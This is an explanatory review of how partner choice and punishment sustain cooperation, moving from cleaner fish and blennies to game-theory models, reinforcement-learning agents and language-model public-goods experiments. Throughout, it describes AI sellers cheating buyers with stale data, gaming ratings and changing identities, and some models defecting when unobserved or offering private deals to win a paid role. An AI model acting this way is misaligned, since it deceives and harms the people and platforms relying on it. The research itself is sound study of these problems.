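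The evidence comes from observing only five fish, without an experiment, and does not show whether biting cleaners eat better than ordinary ones. Clients avoided the biting cleaners more often, so watching still gave them some protection. The cleaners could have learned, without planning anything, that good meals tend to follow when they stroke small fish.

The trick works because the client judges a cleaner only by the last visit it saw, and because how a cleaner treats a small fish is a poor guide to how it will treat a large one. An AI agent could exploit customer ratings in the same way. Suppose a seller fills 100 orders of one cent each honestly and then cheats on one order of $5. It has been honest in 99% of its orders, but those orders account for only a sixth of the money it received. A rating that weighted each order by its value would reveal this, but only after the buyer had lost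 the $5.

### Males that punish females

Cleaners often work in pairs, usually a male and the largest female in his harem. If the female bites a client, she gets the mucus, but the client leaves and the male loses his meal. In *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (2010), Raihani, Grutter and Bshary studied eight pairs feeding from plates that were removed as soon as either fish ate prawn.

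Males chased females more often when the female had made the plate disappear. When the plate returned a minute later, females that had been chased ate less prawn, and the males got more food in total. When a partition prevented males from chasing, the females did not eat less prawn and the males ate no more than before.

Biologists call this third-party punishment because the bite mainly harms the client, not the male. But the male also loses food when the client leaves, and he recovers some of it once the female behaves better, so he has little reason to leave the punishing to others. Clients benefit too. *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* reports that pairs usually give better service than single cleaners, mainly because females cooperate more when a male is present.

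A male cleaner fish may gain less from punishing a partner whose interests are close to his own. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* discusses the possibility that males punish strangers more because harming an established mate also harms themselves. Two AI agents that sell a joint service might face the same choice about whether to punish. If one sends stale data and the customer leaves, the other loses income and has a reason to penalize its partner. But if it depends on that partner for future sales, a harsh penalty could hurt them both.

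### Chasing that protects the whole shoal

Another group of reef fish shows how punishment can help bystanders. Sabre-tooth blennies sneak up behind other fish, bite off scales and mucus, and give nothing in return. Bshary and Bshary, in *Interactions Between Sabre-Tooth Blennies and Their Reef Fish Victims* (2010), recorded 1,932 encounters between 12 blennies and other fish. Residents were much more likely than visitors to chase a blenny, just as they are with cleaners. A blenny nearly always retreats after one bite, so chasing it does not prevent a second bite in the same attack, and any benefit has to come later.

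In *Punishment and the emergence of public goods in a marine host–parasite complex*, Andrea Bshary (2011) trained 18 blennies with two plates of different colours. One plate withdrew when a blenny bit it, and the other chased the blenny. When the blennies could then choose between the plates, 17 of the 18 more often attacked the one that withdrew. On the reef, a blenny chased by a scalefin anthias (a fish that lives in shoals) was more likely to attack a different species next, so the chase protected the rest of the shoal.

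That protection is a public good, so each fish might be expected to leave the chasing to others. Species that live in larger groups did chase less, but fish in groups of 40 to 60 still chased blennies about half the time. This may be because a fish that doesn't chase risks becoming the next target. In a laboratory experiment, blennies seemed able to tell similar-looking fish apart and to prefer to attack those that didn't chase.

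However, some blennies switch between species whatever their victims do, so chasing them makes less difference. Chasing also doesn't make a blenny a useful partner, because it then bites another fish. Similarly, a buyer that penalises a fraudulent AI seller might protect itself, and perhaps similar buyers, while the seller moves on to buyers that check less.

### What the control depends on

Clients don't always need to control their cleaners. Caribbean cleaning gobies prefer parasites to mucus, and their clients don't chase them or switch cleaners after jolting. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a service that is easier to provide honestly than to fake. When cheating does benefit the cheater, the methods that clients use to control *L. dimidiatus* depend on conditions that a market for agents may lack.

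A fixed station lets clients find a good cleaner again and avoid a bad one. Clients jolt more often with *L. bicolor*, which roams, than with *L. dimidiatus*, which keeps a station. *L. bicolor* gives better service in the core of its range, where it is likely to meet the same clients again soon. An AI agent has no location that customers can return to, only an identity that it may be able to change, so being free to choose partners helps customers only if they can recognise the agents they want to avoid.

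Cleaners also get feedback more than 2,000 times a day. Bshary and Grutter think this is why they learned the plate task in six trials. Many primates fail a similar task, in which they must point at the smaller of two amounts of food to get the larger. An AI agent may make as many sales in a day, but losing a customer changes the agent's behaviour only if the loss is recorded in its memory or its owner adjusts it in response.

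A cleaner's conduct is also easy to observe. The client feels a bite at once and knows which cleaner took it, and nearby fish can see the client dart away. By contrast, a buyer that discovers only a week later that a hotel price was wrong may not know which supplier sent it, and other buyers will have learned nothing from watching the sale.

Finally, the fish that punish stand to gain from it. The resident will need the same cleaner again, the male cleaner eats more when the plate returns, and the anthias is less likely to be the blenny's next victim. A visitor that can avoid the cheat in future swims away instead. Similarly, an AI buyer that has lost five cents to a seller it will never deal with again has little reason to spend anything on punishing that seller.

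## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can choose and leave partners?

In most simulations, agents that can leave their partners cooperate more than agents that can't. But the option to leave also helps cheats, which can move on before their partners retaliate. Whether leaving increases cooperation depends largely on what a cheat loses by starting again with someone new. Nearly all the evidence comes from simple learning programs rather than language models.

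### When losing a partner deters cheating

A client fish that swims away deprives the cleaner of food only until the next client arrives. The same is true of a buyer that leaves an AI seller. The threat of leaving deters cheating if

gain from cheating once < value of keeping this partner − value of what the cheat finds next.

The seller in the earlier example charges 5 cents for a set of hotel prices and saves 1 cent by sending old ones. If checking the prices is its only expense, it earns 4 cents on an honest delivery and 5 on a stale one. Suppose the buyer would order every day indefinitely, but leaves for good after one stale delivery. If a seller without a buyer has a chance *q* of finding one in time for the next day's order, a seller that cheats misses (1 − *q*)/*q* orders on average and loses 4 cents of profit on each.

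| Chance of finding a new buyer each day | Orders missed | Profit lost (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The gain from cheating is always 1 cent, so the seller breaks even at 80%. Above that, it does best to cheat every buyer it meets. If it can always find a new buyer at once, the next buyer is worth as much as the last one, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero.

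This calculation assumes that every cheated buyer notices and leaves. If only half of them do, because they miss the error or don't bother to compare sellers, cheating is worthwhile for the seller once *q* is above two-thirds. Public registries of agents make it easier for a cheated buyer to find another seller, but also for the cheating seller to find another buyer.

### Starting slowly with new partners

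Buyers can restore the deterrent by making new partnerships less profitable at first. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a game in which two players start over whenever one cooperates and the other defects. Each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0.

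If partners cooperate from the first round, a cheat can get 5 points every round by defecting and then moving to a new partner. If partners instead both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, an honest player gets 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on, while a cheat gets 1, 5, 1, 5, which averages 3. One opening round of mutual defection is therefore not quite enough, because the cheat does as well as the honest player in the long run. With two such rounds, the cheat gets 1, 1, 5 over and over, an average of about 2.3, which is less than the honest player's long-run average of 3.

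Game theorists call these opening rounds a hazing period or a trust-building phase. An AI buyer could do something similar by asking each new seller to fill one order without pay. The hotel-price seller would then spend 1 cent on the trial order and earn 5 cents by cheating on the first paid one. Even if it could always find another buyer immediately, it would average 2 cents a day, half of what it would earn by staying honest.

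But honest sellers also have to go through the trial, and must repeat it whenever a buyer leaves for an innocent reason. Competition may not keep the trial short, either. When Russell and his colleagues modelled how strategies spread, populations tended to settle on longer trials than cooperation required, because a wider range of starting conditions led to them.

### How leaving brings cooperators together

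In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulated how strategies evolve with and without the option to leave a partner. A hundred players played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Some pairs split up at random after each round, and in one version players could also choose to leave. Players without a partner got a new one at random and knew nothing about that partner's past. Average cooperation was 42% higher with the option to leave, across the payoffs and chances of staying paired that they tried. The exact figure depends on that range, but the option to leave didn't reduce cooperation anywhere in it.

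This result wasn't obvious in advance, because the option to leave rules out full cooperation. If everyone cooperated from the first round, a player that defected and then left would do better than the rest. Cooperators therefore need to start slowly here too.

Being able to leave helps partly because cooperators spend more of their rounds with each other. Suppose two strategies both defect in the first round and then cooperate. One leaves any partner that defects after the first round, while the other stays but never cooperates with that partner again. Each player gets 2 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. If only one defects, it gains 3 and its partner loses 1. If each pair has an 80% chance of continuing after each round unless one partner leaves, two leavers stay together for five rounds on average, while a leaver and a defector stay together for only 1.8. When half the population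 always defects, leavers therefore spend 74% of their rounds with each other. The table shows the average payoffs per round under these rules.

| Share that always defects | Cooperators that leave | Defectors facing them | Cooperators that stay and retaliate | Defectors facing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

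When defectors are rare, retaliating works better than leaving, because it keeps the defector with a partner that will never cooperate with it again, while leaving frees the defector to exploit someone else. But when 90% of players defect, cooperators that leave earn more than the defectors, and cooperators that stay to retaliate earn less than the defectors.

Cooperation eventually broke down whether or not players could leave. While everyone cooperates, players that can no longer respond to cheating do as well as the rest, so they can become common by chance. Defectors can then take over. Foster and Kokko's hosts stopped choosing partners because choosing put them at a disadvantage, but here the response can disappear even though keeping it brings no disadvantage. However, populations with the option to leave escaped universal defection sooner.

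Refusing to play at all has a different effect from leaving one partner for another. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, note that when players can sit out for a safe payoff, cooperators, defectors and loners (those who sit out) usually replace one another in an endless cycle. An owner has this kind of option if their agent can do the work itself instead of buying it.

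### Treating partners differently without leaving

Agents can also respond to bad partners without leaving them. In Morozov and Feigel's *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), each individual's willingness to cooperate depends on whom it meets. Morozov told Nautilus (*Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?*, 2026) that in the usual model, where each individual treats everyone alike, cooperation collapses into defection within about 500 generations. In the new model, groups can form whose members cooperate with each other, and perhaps with a second group, while cheating a third.

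Press coverage makes this cooperation look more dependable than it is. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that populations repeatedly became highly cooperative across thousands of simulations. But BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* shows two populations simulated over 2,000 generations, and only one became cooperative. The other collapsed. Morozov also describes a group that spreads because everyone else cooperates with it, although its own members cheat each other. Once that group takes over, cooperation collapses.

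The model requires individuals to recognise each other from one meeting to the next, which is hard to guarantee among agents that can change their identities. It also allows for cooperation in which agents could deal fairly with their own group and cheat everyone else, which would be unwelcome in a market.

### Agents that learn whom to leave

In the models described so far, strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. In reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train language models, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that earned more reward. The experiments on partner choice mostly use a simple form called Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation.

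Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that selfish Q-learning agents learned to cooperate when they could choose their partners. They learned tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. Agents with random partners learned always to defect. The agents that could choose had unusual freedom, since they could see any candidate's last move and pick that candidate without its consent.

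A record that short is easy to exploit. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) points out that an agent could cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then cheat it, as biting cleaner fish seem to do when they stroke small clients. The earlier experiment did not explore this possibility. Reputations are not enough by themselves, either. In Anastassacos, García and colleagues' *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), simple Q-learning agents with reputations settled into undesirable patterns unless the researchers steered them away.

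Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave agents much less choice. Twenty agents played in pairs for 20 rounds at a time. Before each round, either partner could leave, and both then got random new partners from the agents available. An agent could see only its current partner's last move.

The agents learned to defect within the first 500 episodes (sets of 20 rounds). They then learned two rules about partners: *Out-for-Tat*, which means staying with a cooperator and leaving a defector, and always staying. Cooperation spread only after that. By episode 100,000, nearly 80% of agents cooperated, and in longer runs the share levelled off at about 85%. When partners were reassigned at random every round, defection quickly took over.

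Leung and Turrini think Out-for-Tat was easy to learn because leaving a defector didn't reduce an agent's payoff. It might in a real market, where a buyer has to find another seller and perhaps adapt its software. The agents kept tit-for-tat as well as the option to leave, so the experiment doesn't show that the option to leave would have sustained cooperation by itself. By the end, the few remaining defectors made most of the decisions to leave, since most cooperators already had partners worth keeping.

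In that study, agents could still see a new partner's last move before playing. Russell, Leung and Turrini removed that information too, and the agents learned, without being programmed to, to start each partnership with a hazing period in which they defected but stayed no matter what the partner did. In later rounds they switched to tit-for-tat and Out-for-Tat.

### Loyalty to defectors

Staying with a partner helps cooperation when the partner cooperates, but it also protects partners who defect. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini studied this in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, using a network of 1,000 agents with about 30 neighbours each. At each step, two linked agents either reconsidered their link or compared earnings. If they compared earnings, one might copy the other's choice to cooperate or defect. The agents used Q-learning to learn when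 to cut a link.

In the prisoner's dilemma, more than 90% of agents adopted Out-for-Tat early on, but cooperation won only if agents reconsidered their links often enough relative to how often they copied each other. If they copied each other too often, defection spread before cooperators could cut their links to defectors, who earned more at first. Having more neighbours made this worse because each cooperator had more links to cut.

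When cooperation won, nearly all agents used Out-for-Tat. When defection won, some agents went back to staying with every partner, because a replacement would probably have been another defector. They became loyal partly because defection was already winning, and Leung and colleagues say that neither development simply caused the other. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, which suggests that this loyalty prevents cooperation.

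Leaving partners too readily can also reduce cooperation. When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat on everyone and made agents reconsider links very often, cooperation fell again. Cooperators had cut off the defectors so completely that some pairs of defectors were linked only to each other. The rules didn't let an agent drop its last partner, so these pairs could neither leave nor copy anyone more cooperative. A market that excludes cheats might similarly leave them with no honest partners to learn from, though the exclusion would at least protect everyone else.

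### Leaving doesn't help if all partners are alike

Leaving a bad partner is worthwhile only if the next one is likely to be better. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) expresses this as a mathematical condition. In the paper's model, each agent cooperates with some probability, which it adjusts by trial and error. Cooperating raises the partner's payoff by *b* and lowers the agent's own by *c*.

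Suppose that agents play two rounds and stay together for the second only if both cooperated in the first. An agent that defects in the first round will certainly get a new partner. An agent that cooperates will keep its partner if the partner also cooperated, and such a partner is more likely than average to cooperate again. On average, this raises the chance of having a cooperative partner in the second round by the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating. Cooperating in both rounds costs 2*c* in total, so agents learn to cooperate more if

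b × variance > 2c.

If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the variance is 0.25, the maximum, and the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. If every agent cooperates with the same probability, the variance is zero, and no benefit is large enough. The requirement is easier to meet when there are more rounds, because agents can then benefit from a good partner for longer. Even then, cooperation in this model increases but never becomes universal.

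Russell and colleagues also prove that the agents end up defecting if they always stay or always switch, whatever mix they start from. These agents do not react to a partner's earlier moves, so they cannot retaliate even if they stay together. Surprisingly, a rule that keeps two agents together only if both defected works as well as Out-for-Tat over two rounds. Under that rule, an agent that cooperates always gets a new partner, while one that defects may have to stay with a partner that is less likely than average to cooperate.

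The variance condition matters for AI agents because many of them may run on the same few models. If a hundred sellers all use one model with similar instructions, a cheated buyer can switch sellers but has little reason to expect better from any of the others. Counting the available sellers would therefore overstate how much choice the buyer has.

### Do language models notice good and bad partners?

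A language model can use partner choice to deter cheats only if it distinguishes good partners from bad ones and acts on the difference. *SODE* tested whether five small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, could make that distinction. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3, Olmo 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1), and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3). In one test, each model played a single round with a stranger after seeing the stranger's public score and a short history. The reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, compared with a 37-point difference for the instruction-tuned models.

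That result is more encouraging than the weak effect of reputation in *CoopEval*, but *SODE*'s task was easier. Its models saw a simple score that matched the stranger's history and decided only once, whereas those in *CoopEval* had to interpret records of earlier games and keep playing. *SODE* also didn't test what happens when the score is false.

The models also cooperated somewhat more when they knew their choices would be recorded publicly, by about 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. When choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with the highest possible reputation score than against those just below it. Agents may therefore be more likely to cheat a partner with a perfect reputation when cheating has no consequences.

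The two kinds of model differed most after a partner had betrayed them. In 30-round games, the reasoning models' cooperation rate was 49 points lower after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. The instruction-tuned models hardly reacted on average, but Llama's cooperation rate was 28 points higher after a betrayal.

*SODE* also put five copies of one model together and told two of them to keep cooperating even when others defected. The other three cooperated more than in groups without such partners when the model was a reasoning model, but less when it was instruction-tuned. The three could not seek out the two reliable cooperators, because the experiment assigned all partners and hid each partner's identity.

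These tests therefore show whether a model responds to a partner's conduct, but not whether it would leave a bad partner for a better one. Larger models may respond more sensibly than these five. But a buyer that behaved as Llama did could keep ordering from a seller that cheats it even if it were free to leave, and the seller would then have no reason to stop cheating.

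## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can punish one another?

People contribute much more to a common pool when they can punish free-riders, but there is little evidence that language models contribute more under the same conditions. Many models hardly punish, some punish the players that contributed most, and in one family of models contributions were slightly lower when players could punish. Penalties look more promising when one agent or the platform has the job of imposing them, or when the punisher gains from punishing.

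Punishment matters most when leaving a bad partner is a poor option. A buyer can drop a bad seller, but the three hotel agents share one table of prices, so an agent that leaves to avoid a free-rider also loses the honest agent's prices.

### How large must a fine be?

Since a unit put into a public goods game returns only *r/n* to the player that gave it, withholding the unit gains 1 − *r/n*. If other players fine it an amount *f* with probability *p*, the fine deters it when

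p × f > 1 − r/n.

In the three-player game with a factor of 1.5, a player gains 0.5 by withholding. To deter this, a fine must be more than 0.5 if it is certain, 1 if it comes half the time, and 5 if it comes a tenth of the time.

The punisher also has to pay for the fine. In most experiments, a player spends 1 token to take 3 from another, so a fine of 1 token costs the punisher a third of a token. If the fine makes the defector contribute in the next round, everyone's payout rises by 0.5 tokens. The punisher ends up 0.17 ahead, while the other contributor gains the full 0.5. Each contributor would therefore rather the other did the punishing, which is called second-order free-riding.

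Larger groups make this worse. With 30 players and the same factor, each player gains only 0.05 a round when a defector starts cooperating, so the punisher needs seven rounds to recover the third of a unit it gave up to punish. The 28 other players get the same gain without punishing anyone. If the defector doesn't change, or the game is about to end, the punisher ends up with a net loss.

### Models that could choose a group with punishment

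Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would spend their own tokens to punish one another. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how much to put into that group's pool. The pool was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. Only one group allowed sanctions. Its members had 20 more tokens, and could spend each one either to take 3 tokens from another member or to give another member 1. They kept any they didn't spend.

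The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. Agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could track a free-rider from round to round. Even so, effective punishment could have taken few tokens. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that withholds its 20 tokens comes out 15.4 tokens ahead, and the other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each.

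The table compares the models with people who played the 2006 experiment on which the game is based.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
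| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The four models without special training in reasoning (Llama, DeepSeek and the two versions of GPT-4o) cooperated more as the game went on. The reasoning models failed in three ways. Agents running on o1-mini left the group that had sanctions and stopped contributing. With low or medium reasoning, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever the others did. With high reasoning, o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting, and so did o1-preview. Each of these last two results comes from a single run.

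When explaining their decisions, agents that became more cooperative appealed to the common good 63 percentage points more often than those that came to defect. The defecting agents more often cited the Nash equilibrium or the advantage of free-riding. These stated reasons may not be the real causes, but the pattern fits Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning tends to reduce giving.

The effect of punishment is less clear. Llama matched people's contributions while handing out about 17 rewards for every punishment, and GPT-4o almost never punished. The threat of punishment may have been enough, but every game included a group that allowed sanctions, so we don't know what these models would have contributed without one. Even when every o3-mini agent joined the group with sanctions and punished fairly often, contributions stayed near 11. The experiment shows that some models cooperate where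 punishment is possible, but not that punishment makes them cooperate.

### What newer tests found

Later experiments are mostly discouraging. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, in games that included a ten-round public goods game with and without punishment. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people, but no model matched people's contributions at the end. Even a trivial change, listing two actions in the opposite order, lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. Bin Tareaf treats all the findings as exploratory, including any about punishment, except the one on how conventions form.

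*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview never cooperated in a public goods game with punishment until they could send one another messages, and then coordinated perfectly. In a related game, an agent running on the open model Mixtral held back from punishing because it might start a cycle of retaliation. That worry is sensible, but if every agent held back for the same reason, no one would punish free-riders.

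Agents that write their own rules also seem reluctant to make members spend tokens on punishment. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B propose rules and vote on them every ten turns. In 30 runs across three settings, no agent proposed that members spend tokens to punish one another. Agents did propose penalties, such as a 5% deduction for low contributors, but compliance was voluntary. A separate search program tested rules before the game and kept those that worked. The resulting rules required agents to contribute everything and to spend a token punishing anyone who didn't. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a scale combining productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that voted. Because the rules required contributions as well as punishment, punishment may explain little of the gain.

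The imposed rules also became harmful when the researchers cut the pool's factor to 0.75, so that each contributed token lost a quarter of its value. The voting agents adjusted and scored 0.54. The agents with imposed rules kept contributing and using punishment to enforce the rules, and their score of 0.48 was the worst of all.

### Why did punishment help people but not Qwen?

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with people. Four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In the version with punishment, players could then spend 1 token to take 3 from another player. The table shows average contributions in the final round for Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes.

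| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | – |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | No clear pattern |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | High contributors |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | No clear pattern |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | High contributors |
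| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | High contributors |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | Low contributors |

Revenge sometimes leads free-riders to punish contributors, but it doesn't seem to explain the punishment of contributors here. Being punished in one round hardly predicted whether an agent would punish in the next. With the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, high contributors already received more punishment in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge.

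Teo's explanation draws on level-*k* theory, in which a level-0 player chooses without considering the others, a level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Teo suggests that a language model recalls a level it associates with the type of game and sticks to it, while people revise their expectations as they play. Some of the evidence fits well. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The largest model usually contributed its standard amount even when told that the round was the last. It did adjust when told what the others would contribute, so it could respond to other players but apparently didn't keep doing so during the game.

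A player that never adjusts would ignore the threat of a fine, which explains why punishment brought no gain, but not why contributions fell by about 2 tokens in four of the six models. Teo attributes the fall to the economic cost of the sanction, because renaming punishment as a "deduction", "fee" or "points" had no consistent effect. But that test is only evidence against the wording as the cause. An experiment would have to vary the cost to show that it was responsible. Punishing the wrong players doesn't fully explain the fall either, since the 3-billion-parameter model had the largest fall and no clear pattern in which players it punished.

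The comparison with people also exaggerates the difference in one respect, because people had more room to improve. Without punishment, they ended at 3 tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter model already contributed 15.56 and could have added at most 4.44. The results are also fragile. With the 14-billion-parameter model, changing only the label moved final contributions between 5.92 and 10.70, a wider range than the supposed effect of punishment. The software also recorded any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

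Punishment clearly didn't help these models the way it helped people, but the reason is unsettled. The account may also not apply to larger models, since Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models did defect in a final round.

### Penalties that grow with each offence

A fine large enough to deter a determined cheat may be too harsh for an honest agent whose software fails once. Graduated penalties start low and rise with each offence. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found them in communities that had managed shared resources successfully. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) works through an example using a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in years of jail. Each player serves 1 year if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it serves none and the other serves 3. Defecting therefore shortens a player's sentence by a year whatever the other player does.

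An institution now counts each player's defections, *k*, and adds λ*k* years whenever that player defects, where λ sets the severity. Defecting stops being worthwhile once λ*k* is more than 1. In the table, λ is 0.4 and *k* is assumed to count only earlier defections.

| Earlier defections | Added penalty (years) | Years saved by defecting again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
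| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

An agent that defects once by accident gets no extra penalty, but a deliberate cheat can defect three times and save 1.8 years before the penalty deters it. Harré expects agents that plan ahead to avoid even the early offences, because penalties accumulate. Under these payoffs, though, they have no reason to do so unless partners also retaliate, since an agent that cheats three times and then stops never faces the higher penalty for its record. If the institution lets old offences expire, as Harré suggests it might, the agent can start cheating again. Low first penalties therefore suit markets where a single act of cheating does little damage. They also require each agent's count of offences to stay with it, because whitewashing would reset the count to zero.

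### Punishment by peers or by a platform

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* compared peer punishment with graduated penalties imposed by a platform. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and bartered for the other two. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added agents that always cheated, until there were 16 of them.

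Under peer punishment, any agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another. Under platform penalties, a program issued a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round suspension, and became more lenient after two clean rounds. It penalized agents that cheated often or that produced or traded too little. The table shows the average earnings of honest agents under five of the eight sets of rules.

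| Rules | First 50 rounds (no added cheats) | Last 50 rounds (16 cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can drop and request partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Platform penalties | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer punishment | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The researchers attribute the poor result of peer punishment to second-order free-riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents that left all the punishing to others would have earned about as much as agents with messages only. Instead, the agents that could punish one another earned 43% less, and they were already far behind before the first added cheat arrived. They may have wasted points punishing one another, or traded less because they feared punishment. The researchers ran each set of rules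 only once, so the small advantage of platform penalties could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the much larger deficit under peer punishment.

Giving one agent the job of punishing removes the temptation to leave it to someone else. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues did this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), using a public goods game in which five players each had 20 tokens and contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens of its own payoff on punishment, with each token taking 3 from a worker. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything, so the manager needs to spend 5 to make that unprofitable. If the worker then contributes fully, the manager gets back 6.4 tokens in the next round alone.

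Adding both a manager and the ability to talk raised the share of decisions in which Grok 3 contributed anything from 16% to 100%, and raised Qwen Plus's share from 0% to between 56% and 76%. Because the groups without managers could not talk, this comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the managers. In a separate test without managers, talking alone brought Grok to 95% and Qwen to 62%.

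The comparison is fairer in groups that mixed five different models and could always talk. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, and by only half a point in the one without it. A manager therefore seems useful mainly when a group contains a persistent defector. The role also needs supervision, because when it came with a salary, five of the six models offered others private deals to win or keep it, compared with two when it was unpaid.

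In the evolutionary model from *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), cooperation was highest when an institution penalised only defectors. When it penalised only those who punished defectors, cooperation almost disappeared, falling below its level without any institution. A marketplace that bans retaliation between its users would therefore have to penalise cheats itself. It would also have to pay for monitoring, as Harré points out, whereas buyers learn something about their own deals for free.

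### Does it help if the punisher gains?

A bean plant saves carbon when it starves a nodule that supplies little nitrogen, and a male cleaner fish gets more food after he chases a female for biting a client. In most of the games above, though, an agent that punishes another is immediately worse off and shares any later benefit with everyone else.

At least one experiment on artificial agents has directly varied whether punishers gain or lose by punishing. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023; journal version 2025), Nayana Dasgupta and Mirco Musolesi trained groups of five agents with a neural-network form of Q-learning. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could punish after each round. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target, but an agent that punished a defector received a reward. When the reward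 was 7 points, a net loss of 3, agents stopped punishing and cooperation failed in every type of group, even where agents had reputations and could choose partners. When the reward was 12 points, a net gain of 2, every type of group learned to cooperate.

In groups where agents could punish only their own partners, they began by punishing many cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 episodes of ten rounds each, they began to punish mainly defectors, and cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. Punishment then became rare, though roughly a tenth of agents kept defecting. In groups where agents could punish players in other pairs, cooperation was higher, but agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Groups that allowed both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least in total, because agents had twice as many chances to punish someone unfairly.

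Combining partner choice and reputation with punishment of an agent's own partner made cooperation steadier and gave the highest total earnings, but combining them with punishment of players in other pairs slowed learning. When agents could see a target's reputation while deciding whether to punish, defection prevailed. Dasgupta and Musolesi think punishment works better when it responds to the target's latest action rather than its older record.

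The reward in this experiment was a bounty from outside the game, four times as large as the defector's loss, so a real market would need a way to fund it. Agents also earn fewer bounties as defectors become rare, which may be why some defectors survived. The simulation always identified defectors correctly, so no agent could collect a reward for a false accusation.

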